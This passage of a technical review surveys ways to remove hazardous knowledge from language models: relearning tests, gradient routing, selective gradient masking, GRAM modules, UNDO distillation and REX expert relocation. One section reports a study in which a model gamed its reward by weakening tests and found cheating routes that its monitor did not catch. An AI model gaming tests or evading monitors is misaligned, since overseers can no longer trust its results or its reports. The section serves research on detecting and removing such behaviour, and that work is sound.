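Lee and colleagues then trained the copies and the oracles on the forget set for 500 steps at several learning rates. The copy that could once process Korean relearned it much faster than the oracle did at every rate, and the arithmetic copy did the same with multiplication and division. A second copy of each oracle, trained from random parameters, relearned about as slowly as the oracle itself, a result that later became the basis for a remedy using distillation. Since both kinds of copy had learned to give the same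 answers, the faster relearning must have come from what remained in the original model's parameters.

Testing only a model's outputs therefore can't establish that content was removed. Low toxicity scores, near-random accuracy on WMDP, and a close match with the oracle's probability for every token in the test text are all compatible with either removal or suppression. Unusual prompts might still reveal a difference, but ordinary benchmarks would not. The models in the language experiment had only 100 million parameters, and Korean made up half of their training data, so a rare subject in a large model may leave weaker traces. Still, one clear counterexample is enough to show that matching outputs don't guarantee matching parameters.

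### The objection that any model can relearn

Relearning proves very little without a comparison, because a neural network will learn almost anything from enough examples. *BLADE* (2026), for instance, reports that its own method and another strong one both perform worse after one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set. The facts may still have been there, or the model may have learned them again from text that states them. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) makes the same criticism of many published tests and recommends that experimenters add as little new information to the model as possible.

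The objection doesn't apply to the ratio $R$, because the oracle trains on the same examples. If both models learn only from the new text, both should need about the same amount of it. Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by testing facts that the retraining text doesn't contain.

A comparison model retrained without the content is hard to obtain, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* calls the retraining computationally infeasible for modern models. With TOFU, the retraining takes little compute because the experimenter only has to repeat the fine-tuning without the chosen authors. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) made this comparison and found that its method slowed relearning more than older methods did, but the model still relearned faster than the retrained one. Because TOFU's facts are learned in fine-tuning, this result may be too optimistic for content learned in pre-training.

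A model can also relearn slowly for reasons other than removal. Some methods deliberately make a model hard to fine-tune, and Deeb and Roger recovered the hidden knowledge from one such model only after a wider search over training settings. A broken model may also relearn slowly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B after unlearning. The RMU version regained about 27 percentage points of accuracy on biology and cybersecurity. Versions whose handling of general text had changed drastically regained little, because they had lost their general abilities along with the hazardous knowledge. Experimenters therefore need to check that a model that resists relearning can still learn other things.

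A model that matches its oracle may still be unsafe to release. The ratio measures whether the edit left anything behind, not the total effort an attacker needs to get the knowledge. If the oracle could learn a dangerous subject from a few hundred public documents, perfect removal would delay the attacker only by the time it takes to collect them and run the training.

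## Training harmful content into removable parameters from the start

Cutting harmful content out of a trained model is difficult largely because nobody chose where the model would store it. Developers can choose the location before training by setting aside a small part of the network. They let harmful text update only those parameters, then delete them after training. Deleting parameters prepared this way is called *excision*.

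The approach is an alternative to data filtering. Like filtering, it normally requires training a new model, but Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) apply it to existing mixture-of-experts models in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*.

### Gradient routing

The general technique comes from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*. Ordinary training works backwards through the network, from the output to the input, to calculate how each parameter affected the loss. Gradient routing multiplies this signal by a weight at chosen points, and the weight depends on the text:

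$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u}\alpha^{i}_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u(z_i)}{\partial v}$$

Here $v$ is a point in the network, such as the output of one neuron, and the sum covers every point $u$ that takes $v$ as an input. The weight $\alpha^{i}_{(v,u)}$ applies to training example $z_i$ on the connection between $v$ and $u$. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary training. A weight of 0 stops the example from changing anything earlier in the network through that connection. The forward pass, in which the model computes its predictions, stays the same, so the whole model can contribute to predicting a virology paper while only the chosen part learns from it.

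Cloud and colleagues tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. Stories that mentioned forests or trees, about 20% of the total, stood in for harmful text. The researchers added neurons to some layers and directed what the model learned from selected words in those stories into the new neurons. After training, they deleted these neurons and briefly retrained the model on the other stories to repair the damage. With complete labels, filtering was the most robust method, and gradient routing did no better than RMU once they corrected for its general damage. With incomplete labels, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but it made the model worse at predicting the other stories.

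They also tried it on virology with a 0.7-billion-parameter model. They picked 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA" and "COVID", and directed what the model learned from those tokens into 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers.

| Increase in loss | Biology papers from WMDP's forget set | Ordinary educational web text |
|---|---|---|
| After deleting the neurons | 1.69 | 1.94 |
| After 32 steps on web text and 20 steps on two of the papers | 0.18 | 0.03 |

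The deletion alone hurt the model's performance on ordinary text more than on virology. Only after the repair, which restored most of the general ability, was there a selective gap in biology. The original proposal had the same sequence of cutting, repairing and testing, and here it worked to some extent. But an increase of 0.18 means the model gave the correct token only about 17% less probability on average, and relearning from two papers is a very weak attack. When Cloud and colleagues ignored the 20 chosen tokens, the gap was still 0.17, so the model had at least lost more than those words.

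### Absorption

A developer who can label all the harmful text can filter it out, so gradient routing is worth using only if it also handles harmful text that nobody labelled. Cloud and colleagues think it does, because unlabelled harmful examples also tend to update the removable parameters, an effect they call *absorption*.

The proposed explanation for absorption has three steps. Training on labelled examples first creates features in the removable part, such as neurons that respond to virology. Those neurons then activate on unlabelled virology papers and improve the model's predictions. This leaves less error to correct, so the rest of the network is less likely to learn the same features.

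In one of their experiments, the researchers trained a model so that learning from the token "California" could affect only one of the numbers in each token's vector across the middle layers. After training, the tokens most strongly associated with that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", though the researchers had not directed learning from those tokens to it.

Absorption requires the removable part to be active when the model reads unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, an older design with a separate expert for each kind of text and only one active at a time. Unlabelled forest stories went through the ordinary expert while the removable expert was inactive, so deleting the removable expert removed the model's knowledge of forests only when every forest story was labelled.

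### Selective gradient masking

The experiments in *Beyond Data Filtering* use a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It sets aside some attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer and divides the training text into three classes:

| Training text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful | Nothing masked | Updates to all other parameters set to zero | Removable part only |
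| Unlabelled or uncertain | Nothing masked | Nothing masked | All |
| Labelled harmless | Removable part set to zero | Nothing masked | All except the removable part |

At the end of training, the developer permanently sets the removable parameters to zero. The rest of the model has already learned to work without them by training on harmless text, so the deletion should do less damage than it did in Cloud and colleagues' virology model.

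The earlier method, from Cloud and colleagues, blocked the training signal at the neurons' outputs. This also changed the updates to other parameters further back, while the weights that carry those outputs onward could still learn from harmful text. Selective gradient masking instead calculates all the updates normally and then discards the unwanted ones. On Wikipedia text, a model trained with the earlier method performed about as well as a model trained on filtered data had after a fifth of its own training.

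### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish. Spanish stood in for harmful content. The removable part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward neurons in each layer. To imitate a classifier that misses some harmful content, they left varying amounts of the Spanish unlabelled.

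Whenever some Spanish lacked a label, selective masking removed more of the language than filtering did, but it also slowed the learning of English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model ended about as good at English as the filtered model had been after 80% of its training. In a test with many combinations of labelling errors, filtering removed as much Spanish as masking only when the classifier found all the Spanish.

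The researchers measured how much the unlabelled text had taught the rest of the model by training ordinary models on all the English and different amounts of Spanish. They then looked for the amount of Spanish that gave an ordinary model the same loss as the masked model had after excision. *Leakage* is that amount divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens the masked model had read. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, it was

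$$\text{leakage}=\frac{N_{\text{ordinary}}}{N_{\text{unlabelled}}}=\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.007$$

The model was trained on 144 million unlabelled tokens and retained about as much as an ordinary model learns from 965,000. The ratio of the second number to the first, called leakage, is about 0.007. With filtering, leakage is always 1, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters.

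The method would probably work less well on hazardous knowledge than these figures suggest. Spanish has its own vocabulary, so it is much easier to separate from English than dangerous virology is from the rest of biology. The researchers also randomly chose which stories to leave unlabelled, whereas a real classifier tends to miss the same kinds of document repeatedly. Those documents may be too unlike the labelled ones for the removable part to absorb.

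Some of the apparent removal may also be suppression that a simple adjustment would undo. After excision, a model may give Spanish words extremely low probabilities, which raises the loss even if it still knows a good deal of Spanish. The researchers corrected for this in their other tests by fitting one adjustment per vocabulary token, but not when they measured leakage.

They looked for absorption directly by running unlabelled text through a masked model and comparing the updates it would cause, relative to the size of the parameters. Spanish text would mostly update the removable part, as the theory predicts, but it would update the other parameters only slightly less than English text would. This is hard to reconcile with such low leakage, and the researchers suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

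### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The second experiment used more realistic labels. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. Wikipedia's own topic classifier supplied the labels, but it labels whole articles, so a lot of biology in articles about other subjects was left unlabeled. The researchers compared masking against two filters, a weak one that deleted only the biology articles and a strict one that also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science.

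The results are easiest to read as a *compute ratio*, the share of an ordinary model's training compute needed to reach the same loss. At a ratio of 1, the model performs as well as the ordinary model, while a low ratio means it has learned little about the subject.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 0.05 | 0.93 | 1.10 |
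| Strict filter | 0.04 | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| Selective gradient masking | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter. It did much less damage to neighbouring subjects than the strict filter, but much more than the weak one. Whether that is a good trade depends on how dangerous the last few per cent of biology would be, which loss doesn't measure.

In general subjects, masking was equivalent to losing 5% to 6% of the training compute relative to an ordinary model (the paper gives both figures). The filtered models did better than the ordinary one because the training time saved on biology went to other subjects. The masked model was about 14% to 17% behind the filtered models.

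The researchers then tested for relearning by fine-tuning each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched the ordinary model's. Each step used about 260,000 tokens of biology.

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied to the ordinary model | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |
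| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

If the filtered models stand in for the oracle, the relearning ratio $R$ is between 0.9 and 1 for masking and about 7 for RMU. The masked model had seen all the labelled biology, yet relearned it no faster than the filtered models, which had not. This is much better than the result Lee and colleagues got by training a model to copy an oracle's outputs. Familiarity with the text's style is also less of a problem here than in the tests on medical journals, because all the articles come from the same encyclopedia.

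The masked model might have relearned slowly only because it was somewhat worse than the filtered models in general subjects. To check this, the researchers repeated the attack on filtered models from earlier in training, when they were as weak in general subjects as the masked model. The masked model took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one, so its small lead in the table probably came from its general weakness, though most of its resistance did not. However, its loss on biology fell faster than the weakly filtered model's at the start of the attack, which suggests that excision had hidden some of the knowledge rather than removed it.

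Repeating the experiment with military history instead of biology gave similar results in predicting text, so the choice of subject doesn't seem to have mattered much. The size of the models might have mattered. At 254 million parameters, they were too small to score meaningfully on WMDP, so the researchers could judge them only by their loss. A model could become much worse at predicting biology articles in general and still keep the few facts that matter for a weapon. The researchers also say that truly harmful text probably makes up less than 4% of a real corpus. With fewer examples, the removable part would have less to learn from before it could absorb anything. They expect the method, like filtering, to be vulnerable to hazardous text in the prompt.

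### Two models from one training run

Before excision, the model should still contain the knowledge that excision removes. A developer could therefore pay for one training run and give the full version to vetted researchers and the restricted version to everyone else. Filtering the training data can't produce both versions from one run, since the filtered model never learned the subject.

In the Wikipedia experiment, the masked model initially did poorly on biology even before excision, with a compute ratio of only 0.15, because biology articles could update only one attention head and 64 neurons per layer. The researchers then made the removable part larger and let biology text update some of the shared parameters. This raised the ratio to 0.70 before excision but left it at 0.12 afterwards, compared with 0.05 for the weak filter. Letting the shared parameters learn more from harmful text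 improves the full version but also leaves more of that knowledge in the restricted version.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, handle this trade-off better. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), gives the model a shared core and several small removable modules, one for each sensitive subject. Each layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are switched on:

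$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $E_1$ is the core's feed-forward block, which is always on, and each other $E_i$ is a module with a switch $m_i$ set to 0 or 1. When the model trains on virology, the core and the virology module are both on. The module learns from every virology batch, while the core learns from only a fraction set by the developer. On general text, a randomly chosen module is sometimes on as well, which trains the core to work with or without the modules.

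For the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each sensitive subject made up about 0.25% of the text, much closer to a realistic share than in the Wikipedia experiment. The general text also included ordinary scientific papers in the same format as the virology papers, so a model could not do well on the virology papers just by learning the format.

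Deleting a module left the model about as bad at that module's subject as a model trained on filtered text, while keeping it left the model about as good as one trained on everything. Each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, so a single training run gives 16 possible versions. Virology performance did not suffer when all the modules were on, although the model had never trained that way. Surprisingly, deleting a module had nearly the same effect as filtering even though the core had learned from about half of the sensitive batches in this experiment.

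In a simpler method, Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text only, froze it, and then trained a small adapter for each sensitive subject. Deleting an adapter leaves a model that was never trained on that subject. The method matched GRAM when the labels were complete, but the adapters interfered with one another when several were active at once.

When Roland and colleagues hid the labels on half of the data, the compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85 for both filtering and adapters but 0.60 for GRAM, which let all the modules learn from the unlabelled text. This is the strongest evidence so far that absorption works on realistic subjects. But a model with a ratio of 0.60 has still learned a lot about virology, and the researchers again hid the labels at random.

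GRAM's relearning test was also much easier to withstand than the one in the Wikipedia experiment. The attacker had 512 passages on each removed subject, or about half a million tokens, and could train on them up to 200 times. The GRAM model resisted this about as well as a filtered model, while a model treated with an unlearning method called MaxEnt recovered most of what it had lost. Roland and colleagues call this attacker limited and expect a larger attack to partly succeed even against filtered models.

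They trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that deleting a module set larger models back further, relative to ordinary models of the same size. As with filtering, larger restricted models are still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues point out. Larger models also resisted relearning more, but this was partly because the attacker had the same half-million tokens at every size while the training data grew with the model.

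It isn't known whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. No Claude model uses GRAM, and Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company isn't sure any ever will.

### Removing single documents

GRAM needs a separate module for each subject, which would be impractical for thousands of subjects. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) wanted to make each of Wikipedia's roughly 6 million articles removable. In each layer of a billion-parameter model, they put 500 shared neurons and 8,000 others, which they call sinks. A random-number generator, seeded with the article's title, picks 100 sinks that are active whenever the model trains on that article. Articles share sinks, but hardly any two articles have the same combination.

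This method doesn't block any updates. The shared neurons are active on every article, so training on one article constantly disturbs what they learned from others. An article's sinks are active much less often and suffer less interference, so they learn the facts found only in that article first. Facts that appear in many articles accumulate in the shared neurons. When Ghosal and colleagues switched off an article's sinks, the model mostly lost the facts unique to that article and kept those that appeared elsewhere, much like a model retrained without the article.

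That is well suited to deleting one person's data or one publisher's work, but could be a problem for hazardous knowledge. If several documents describe the same dangerous method, the shared neurons will learn it, and no single document's sinks will contain it. A developer would have to recognise those documents in advance and treat them as one source. Ghosal and colleagues did this with the Harry Potter books, and their model resisted a relearning attack that reversed ordinary gradient-based unlearning in fewer than 10 steps. But grouping documents this way requires the same labels as filtering them.

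### From knowledge to behaviour

All of these experiments remove a language or a subject, not a tendency such as producing offensive text. The closest test of gradient routing on a tendency targets *reward hacking*, in which a model learns during reinforcement learning to earn the reward in a way the developer did not intend. Developers can penalise the reward hacking that a monitor detects, but the model may then learn to hack the reward in ways the monitor misses.

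In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the monitor to decide which parameters learn and leave the reward unchanged. They freeze a trained model and add two sets of neurons, the first to keep and the second to delete. Attempts that the monitor flags update only the second set, and all other attempts update both. They also train the first set alone on tasks where cheating is impossible.

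In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B, an open model, solved number puzzles by writing a short program and a test for it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, removing a rule from the test, or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor caught only the replaced tests. When Ward and colleagues penalised the cheating it caught, the model stopped replacing tests but removed the rule in about 26% of attempts, none of which the monitor caught. With gradient routing, the model replaced tests in up to 38% of attempts before the deletion and rarely cheated in any way afterwards. It also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than it had before training. When both sets of neurons learned from every attempt, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts after one set was deleted, so the routing accounted for most of the reduction in cheating.

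Absorption may have had little to do with this. During training, the model could already get full reward by replacing the test. Discovering other ways to cheat would not have increased its reward, so there was almost no undetected cheating to absorb. Ward and colleagues offer this explanation and call their evidence for absorption weak. In small exploratory experiments, they did not find the clear separation of updates reported for Spanish and English.

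Another experiment by Ward and colleagues rules out that explanation, because the model learned from fixed examples and could not explore. They trained Qwen3-32B on records of coding tasks. Half of the records contained cheating, and they labelled only a fifth of those. They then gave the model 99 new tasks with a prompt telling it to cheat. The model trained with gradient routing never cheated, while the untrained model and one trained on perfectly filtered records both cheated on about 30% of the tasks. Without that prompt, most methods gave similarly low rates of cheating. They trained only one model per method, and they note that a model that ignores an instruction to cheat may not be what a developer wants.

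The result is still relevant to offensive text, because filtering has done little to prevent tendencies that a model can easily relearn. Gradient routing extends from knowledge to at least one kind of behaviour, and toxicity classifiers have blind spots much like the monitor's. But cheating at a puzzle is a narrow habit that a model acquires late in training, when a developer can watch for it. A model learns to insult people from passages scattered throughout its pre-training text, and none of these groups tried to route those passages into removable parameters. Ward and colleagues also tried to bring the cheating back with a prompt, which is a weaker test than retraining the model on examples of it. GRAM adds no evidence about behaviour, since all four of its modules hold subjects or skills.

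## Removal and retraining combined in an existing model

Developers who want to remove unwanted content usually have a finished model already. Two groups have taken such models through removal, repair and testing. UNDO, by Lee and colleagues, damages every weight in a model, then repairs the model by training it to imitate a version that withholds the unwanted content. REX, by Jin and colleagues, adds new experts to a mixture-of-experts model, steers hazardous text into them and then deletes those experts. Both groups tried to remove knowledge and skills rather than offensive text.

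### Copying a suppressed model into new weights

UNDO grew out of the oracle-copying experiment, in which the copy that started from the original model's parameters relearned Korean quickly, while the copy that started from random parameters relearned it slowly. Lee and colleagues compare this to an algebra teacher who pretends not to know algebra, so the students don't learn it. Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, seems to transfer only the abilities that appear in those outputs.

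*Unlearn-and-distil* uses a suppressed model as the teacher, since an oracle is usually unavailable. The first step applies an unlearning method that needs little compute. It hid Korean in one model from the earlier experiment and multiplication and division in the other. The second step trains a new model from random parameters to imitate each suppressed model.

MaxEnt, one of the three unlearning methods, trains a model to give every token the same probability on the forget set. It raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. Guessing evenly among the model's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of $\ln 256{,}000 \approx 12.45$, so the teacher's predictions on Korean text gave a student almost nothing to learn from.

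The student models resisted relearning better than their teachers in every combination of method and task, and some resisted nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. The weakest result was for RMU on arithmetic, where RMU had suppressed the skill poorly and the student relearned it quickly.

### Damaging the weights instead of replacing them

Distilling into a completely new model takes about as many training steps as pre-training did. UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, saves some of them by starting the student as a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

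$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\,\beta\,N$$

Here $N$ is random noise of the kind developers use to initialise a new network, and $\beta$ sets its size. $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the old weights). At $\alpha=0.6$, every weight keeps 40% of its value. Lee and colleagues mostly set $\beta$ to 0.1, so the damage consisted largely of shrinking the weights, and they found that changing $\beta$ mattered much less than changing $\alpha$.

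The damaged student then learns to imitate the suppressed teacher until it regains 95% of the teacher's performance on the material to keep. This is the repair step of the original proposal, with the teacher's predictions replacing curated text. The training text can be unfiltered because the student learns to match the teacher's predictions rather than the actual next words in the text.

To measure the benefit, Lee and colleagues attacked each model with relearning and compared its performance $P$ on the removed content:

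$$\text{robustness}=\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{suppressed}}}{P_{\text{filtered}}-P_{\text{suppressed}}}$$

A robustness value of 0 means the repaired model relearned as much as its suppressed teacher, and 1 means it resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. In the Korean experiment, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the amount of repair training. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the retrained model with 60% to 80% of the compute and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data.

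The saving in labels probably matters more than the saving in compute. Lee and colleagues measured compute in training steps, which leaves out the compute needed to run the teacher on the same text. Running a model forwards takes about a third as much compute as a training step. If the teacher is the same size as the student, 60% to 80% of the steps would therefore take about 80% to 107% of the compute of retraining, unless the developer had stored the teacher's predictions in advance.

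Weaker settings take less compute but are also less effective. A commenter on the group's post pointed out that reaching 50% robustness took about 30% of the compute needed to train from scratch, and called this "brutally expensive". The group replied that companies may have faster ways to distil. Many companies also already distil large models into smaller ones to reduce running costs, so they would only have to add the suppression step beforehand.

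### UNDO on hazardous knowledge

Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, using Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They suppressed the knowledge with MaxEnt or RMU, shrank every weight by a quarter without adding noise, and distilled on 300 million tokens of web text, encyclopedia articles and chat data. They then attacked the resulting model in seven ways, varying the relearning data, passage length and learning rate.

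UNDO made the model slower to relearn in every case, but the repair was incomplete, leaving the MMLU score about five points lower. Once Lee and colleagues took that loss into account, UNDO was no better than the other robust methods they tested. They also couldn't damage the model more without losing too much of the score. With $\alpha$ at 0.35, it recovered only to 37%, compared with 55% for the original model. At 0.6, the setting they had used in most of their comparisons on Korean and arithmetic, it stayed at 25%, the same as guessing.

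They blame too little training. They retrained Gemma-2-2B on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the 2 trillion Google used to train it. In the Korean experiment, repairing a model at $\alpha=0.6$ had taken about 35% as much text as pre-training. For Gemma-2-2B, that would be 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times as many as they used. A large developer could afford this, but the successful experiments used models of only 100 million and 300 million parameters. Korean, like Spanish, is also unusually easy to separate from English.

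The second difference may be more serious. In another small experiment, Lee and colleagues suppressed a model's ability to tell stories involving trees and distilled it into a new student. The student relearned the ability quickly, which would not have happened if they had filtered the training data. A teacher's predictions on harmless text can reveal other information it has learned. One of them gives the example of a company with two data centres, one in a secret location. Given a harmless sentence about the other data centre, the teacher may still assign the secret location a high probability, so the student learns both locations. Dangerous and ordinary biology have a lot in common, as do stories with and without trees, so a student that imitates a teacher on ordinary biology could also learn some dangerous biology.

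### How much damage removal requires

In the essay *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, one of UNDO's authors doubts that any method can robustly remove a capability from a finished model without much work. The author argues that training builds structures that are useful for prediction in general, and that a capability is one consequence of those structures rather than a separate module. Removing the capability therefore means rebuilding the structures, which takes work in proportion to how much has to change. The author thinks robust removal requires enough damage to the model, but that such damage does not guarantee it.

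To explain why a fresh student inherits so little, the essay also cites research on *subliminal learning*, in which a teacher's traits pass to a student through seemingly unrelated data, but only if the two models started from the same weights. UNDO's student starts from a shrunken version of its teacher's weights, so the protection is only partial, which fits the finding that robustness grows with $\alpha$. The same reasoning casts doubt on distillation without damage. In *DUET*, Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026) train a model to imitate a copy of itself that is prompted to refuse certain questions. Both copies have the same weights, so the training probably only suppresses the knowledge.

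However, damage alone is a poor guide to robustness. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) challenges earlier work suggesting that an unlearned model resists relearning better the further its weights have moved from the original. Total distance can't distinguish a change that targets the unwanted knowledge from random noise or damage to everything else, so the paper proposes measuring where a change is concentrated as well as how large it is. UNDO spreads its damage throughout the model, weakening the weights for English grammar as much as those for Korean, and then uses most of its compute to relearn grammar. Lee and colleagues agree with commenters that aiming the noise at the weights most responsible for the unwanted content is promising, though this again requires finding those weights.

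### Redirecting content into new neurons

A developer can avoid searching for those weights by adding new ones and steering the content into them. Gradient routing does this during the original training. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, did it afterwards, with image classifiers that had learned from partly corrupted data. They assumed that the developer had found only some of the bad examples, in some tests as few as 10%. Repairing the model by training it on the rest of the data would teach it the corruption again, because the rest still included bad examples.

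REM is designed to handle corruption that returns during retraining. It adds neurons with random weights, removes what corruption it can from the old part of the network using only the known bad examples, and then trains on the remaining data in a way that directs any returning corruption into the new neurons. Finally, it switches those neurons off. The method worked across a wider range of cases than older methods, each of which failed badly on some kind of corruption.

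Bad examples left in the repair data restore more of the corruption when it follows a regular pattern. If an attacker has put the same visual trigger on many pictures, a few missed examples are enough to bring back the model's response to all of them. If the bad examples are randomly mislabelled pictures, the model relearns only the wrong labels that remain in the data. Offensive text seems closer to the first case, because insults follow common patterns, while an obscure laboratory fact is closer to the second. A few overlooked documents could therefore do more to restore a tendency than to restore a body of facts, although Schoepf and colleagues' evidence comes only from small image models.

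### How REX works

REX (Relocating into Removable EXperts) applies a similar idea to large language models. Jin and colleagues tested it on three recent open mixture-of-experts models, Intern-S2, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. They ran six experiments, removing biology and cybersecurity knowledge separately from each model. Intern-S2 and Qwen3.5 have 256 experts in each layer, and the router sends each token to eight of them.

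They begin by counting how often the router picks each expert $i$ on hazardous text and on general text, and rank the experts by the difference:

$$\Delta_i=f_i^{\text{hazardous}}-f_i^{\text{general}}$$

In each layer, the method copies the eight experts with the largest differences and adds the copies to the model. It ranks experts by difference because ranking by $f_i^{\text{hazardous}}$ alone would mostly select general-purpose experts that are active on any text. It then weakens the originals by multiplying them by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7. At full strength, the originals would compete with the copies for hazardous text, and setting them to zero would severely damage the model's general ability.

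The next stage applies selective gradient masking, with the added experts as the removable part. The router trains on both hazardous and general text. All parameters except the router and the experts it chooses from stay fixed, including the attention heads. In the biology experiments on Intern-S2 and Qwen3.5, this stage used 164 million tokens of hazardous text and 109 million of general text, a tiny amount compared with pre-training.

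Two extra loss terms train the router. Let $m$ be the average share of the routing weight that goes to the added experts. The first term applies a penalty when this share is too low on hazardous text or too high on general text:

$$\text{penalty}_{\text{hazardous}}=w_1\,[a-m]_+\,,\qquad \text{penalty}_{\text{general}}=w_2\,[m-b]_+$$

The notation $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ set the strength of the penalties. For Intern-S2, the floor $a$ was 75% and the ceiling $b$ was 2%. The router could still select an added expert for general text and give it very little weight, so the second term acts on the selection itself:

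$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{general}}\big[\max(0,\ \delta-(s_K-h_{\max}))\big]$$

Here $h_{\max}$ is the router's highest score for any added expert, and $s_K$ is the score of the lowest-ranked original expert selected. The loss is zero only when every added expert scores at least the margin $\delta$ below $s_K$. Training raised the added experts' share of the routing weight on hazardous biology text from 17–27% to 65–76%. Their share on general text was much lower after training, but in Intern-S2's biology experiment it was still 20%, ten times the intended ceiling.

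Jin and colleagues then remove the added experts and lightly apply RMU to the expert blocks of three early layers to clean up what is left.

"Relocating" is a slightly misleading name for this method, because in four of the six experiments it duplicated knowledge rather than moving it. In those four, including the biology experiment with Qwen3.5, the added experts had a learning rate of zero, so they stayed almost exactly as they were when Jin and colleagues copied them. Hazardous text trained only the router. The method weakened one copy of the knowledge and directed hazardous text to the other.

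### What each stage removes

Jin and colleagues' scores on WMDP's biology questions show how much each stage contributes. The last row is for a comparison model, which they made by applying the same cleanup to the original model without adding or removing any experts.

| Stage | Intern-S2 | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.4% | 83.2% | 78.9% |
| After relocation, added experts still attached | 79.4% | 81.8% | 76.2% |
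| After excision | 64.3% | 62.9% | 70.2% |
| After cleanup | 29.6% | 32.4% | 33.6% |
| Cleanup only, applied to the original | 33.3% | 41.6% | 48.5% |

Intern-S2 lost 53.8 points, of which relocation accounts for 4.0, excision for 15.1 and cleanup for 34.7. Cleanup lowered the score more than excision did in all six experiments. In Gemma 4's cybersecurity experiment, excision lowered it by only 1.5 points and cleanup by 18.7. Most of the drop therefore comes from RMU, the method used for cleanup, which further training easily reverses.

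Jin and colleagues instead report that excision lowers Qwen3.5's biology score by 48.4 points, the difference between the cleaned model with the added experts reattached (80.8%) and without them (32.4%). But deleting the same experts before the cleanup lowered the score by only 18.9 points. The drop is probably larger after the cleanup because the added experts, when attached, let hazardous text bypass the experts that RMU has scrambled. If so, some of the knowledge that returns with them was already in the rest of the model, and the cleanup had only blocked it.

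The 15 to 19 points that Intern-S2 and Qwen3.5 lost after excision seem to depend on which experts were deleted. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2 left its biology score at an average of 78.9% over five tries. A harder test for REX would be to delete the eight experts per layer that the original model used most on hazardous text, since a random choice mostly removes experts with no connection to biology.

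The routing losses contribute less than they appear to. After the added experts were deleted, Intern-S2 scored 68.4% with gradient masking alone and 64.3% with the full method. But the full method's score was already about five points lower before the deletion, and the deletion lowered it by 15.1 points, compared with 15.8 for masking alone. The full method's extra training seems to have made the whole model somewhat worse at biology without putting more of the subject into the removable part. Each version was trained only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

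### The cost to ordinary biology

Jin and colleagues write that Qwen3.5's MMLU score changes by less than three points, but they are again comparing the cleaned model with the added experts (80.1%) to the same model without them (77.2%). The original model scored 82.4%, so the whole procedure lowered the score by 5.2 points.

More than half of that loss comes from ten biology and health subjects, including anatomy and nutrition, which make up 15% of the questions. The public model's average score fell from 86.9% to 66.9% on those subjects and from 81.7% to 79.0% on all others.

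Cleanup with RMU alone lowered Intern-S2's score on the biology and health subjects from 88.7% to 85.8%, while the full procedure lowered it to 68.2%. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that RMU only suppresses answers to the hazardous questions, while excision removes the knowledge itself along with related knowledge. That interpretation is reasonable, but it also means that REX removes a broad area of biology and not just the dangerous part. The damage can also extend to other subjects. In the cybersecurity experiment on Gemma 4, the score on a set of school maths problems fell from 71.4% to 53.6%.

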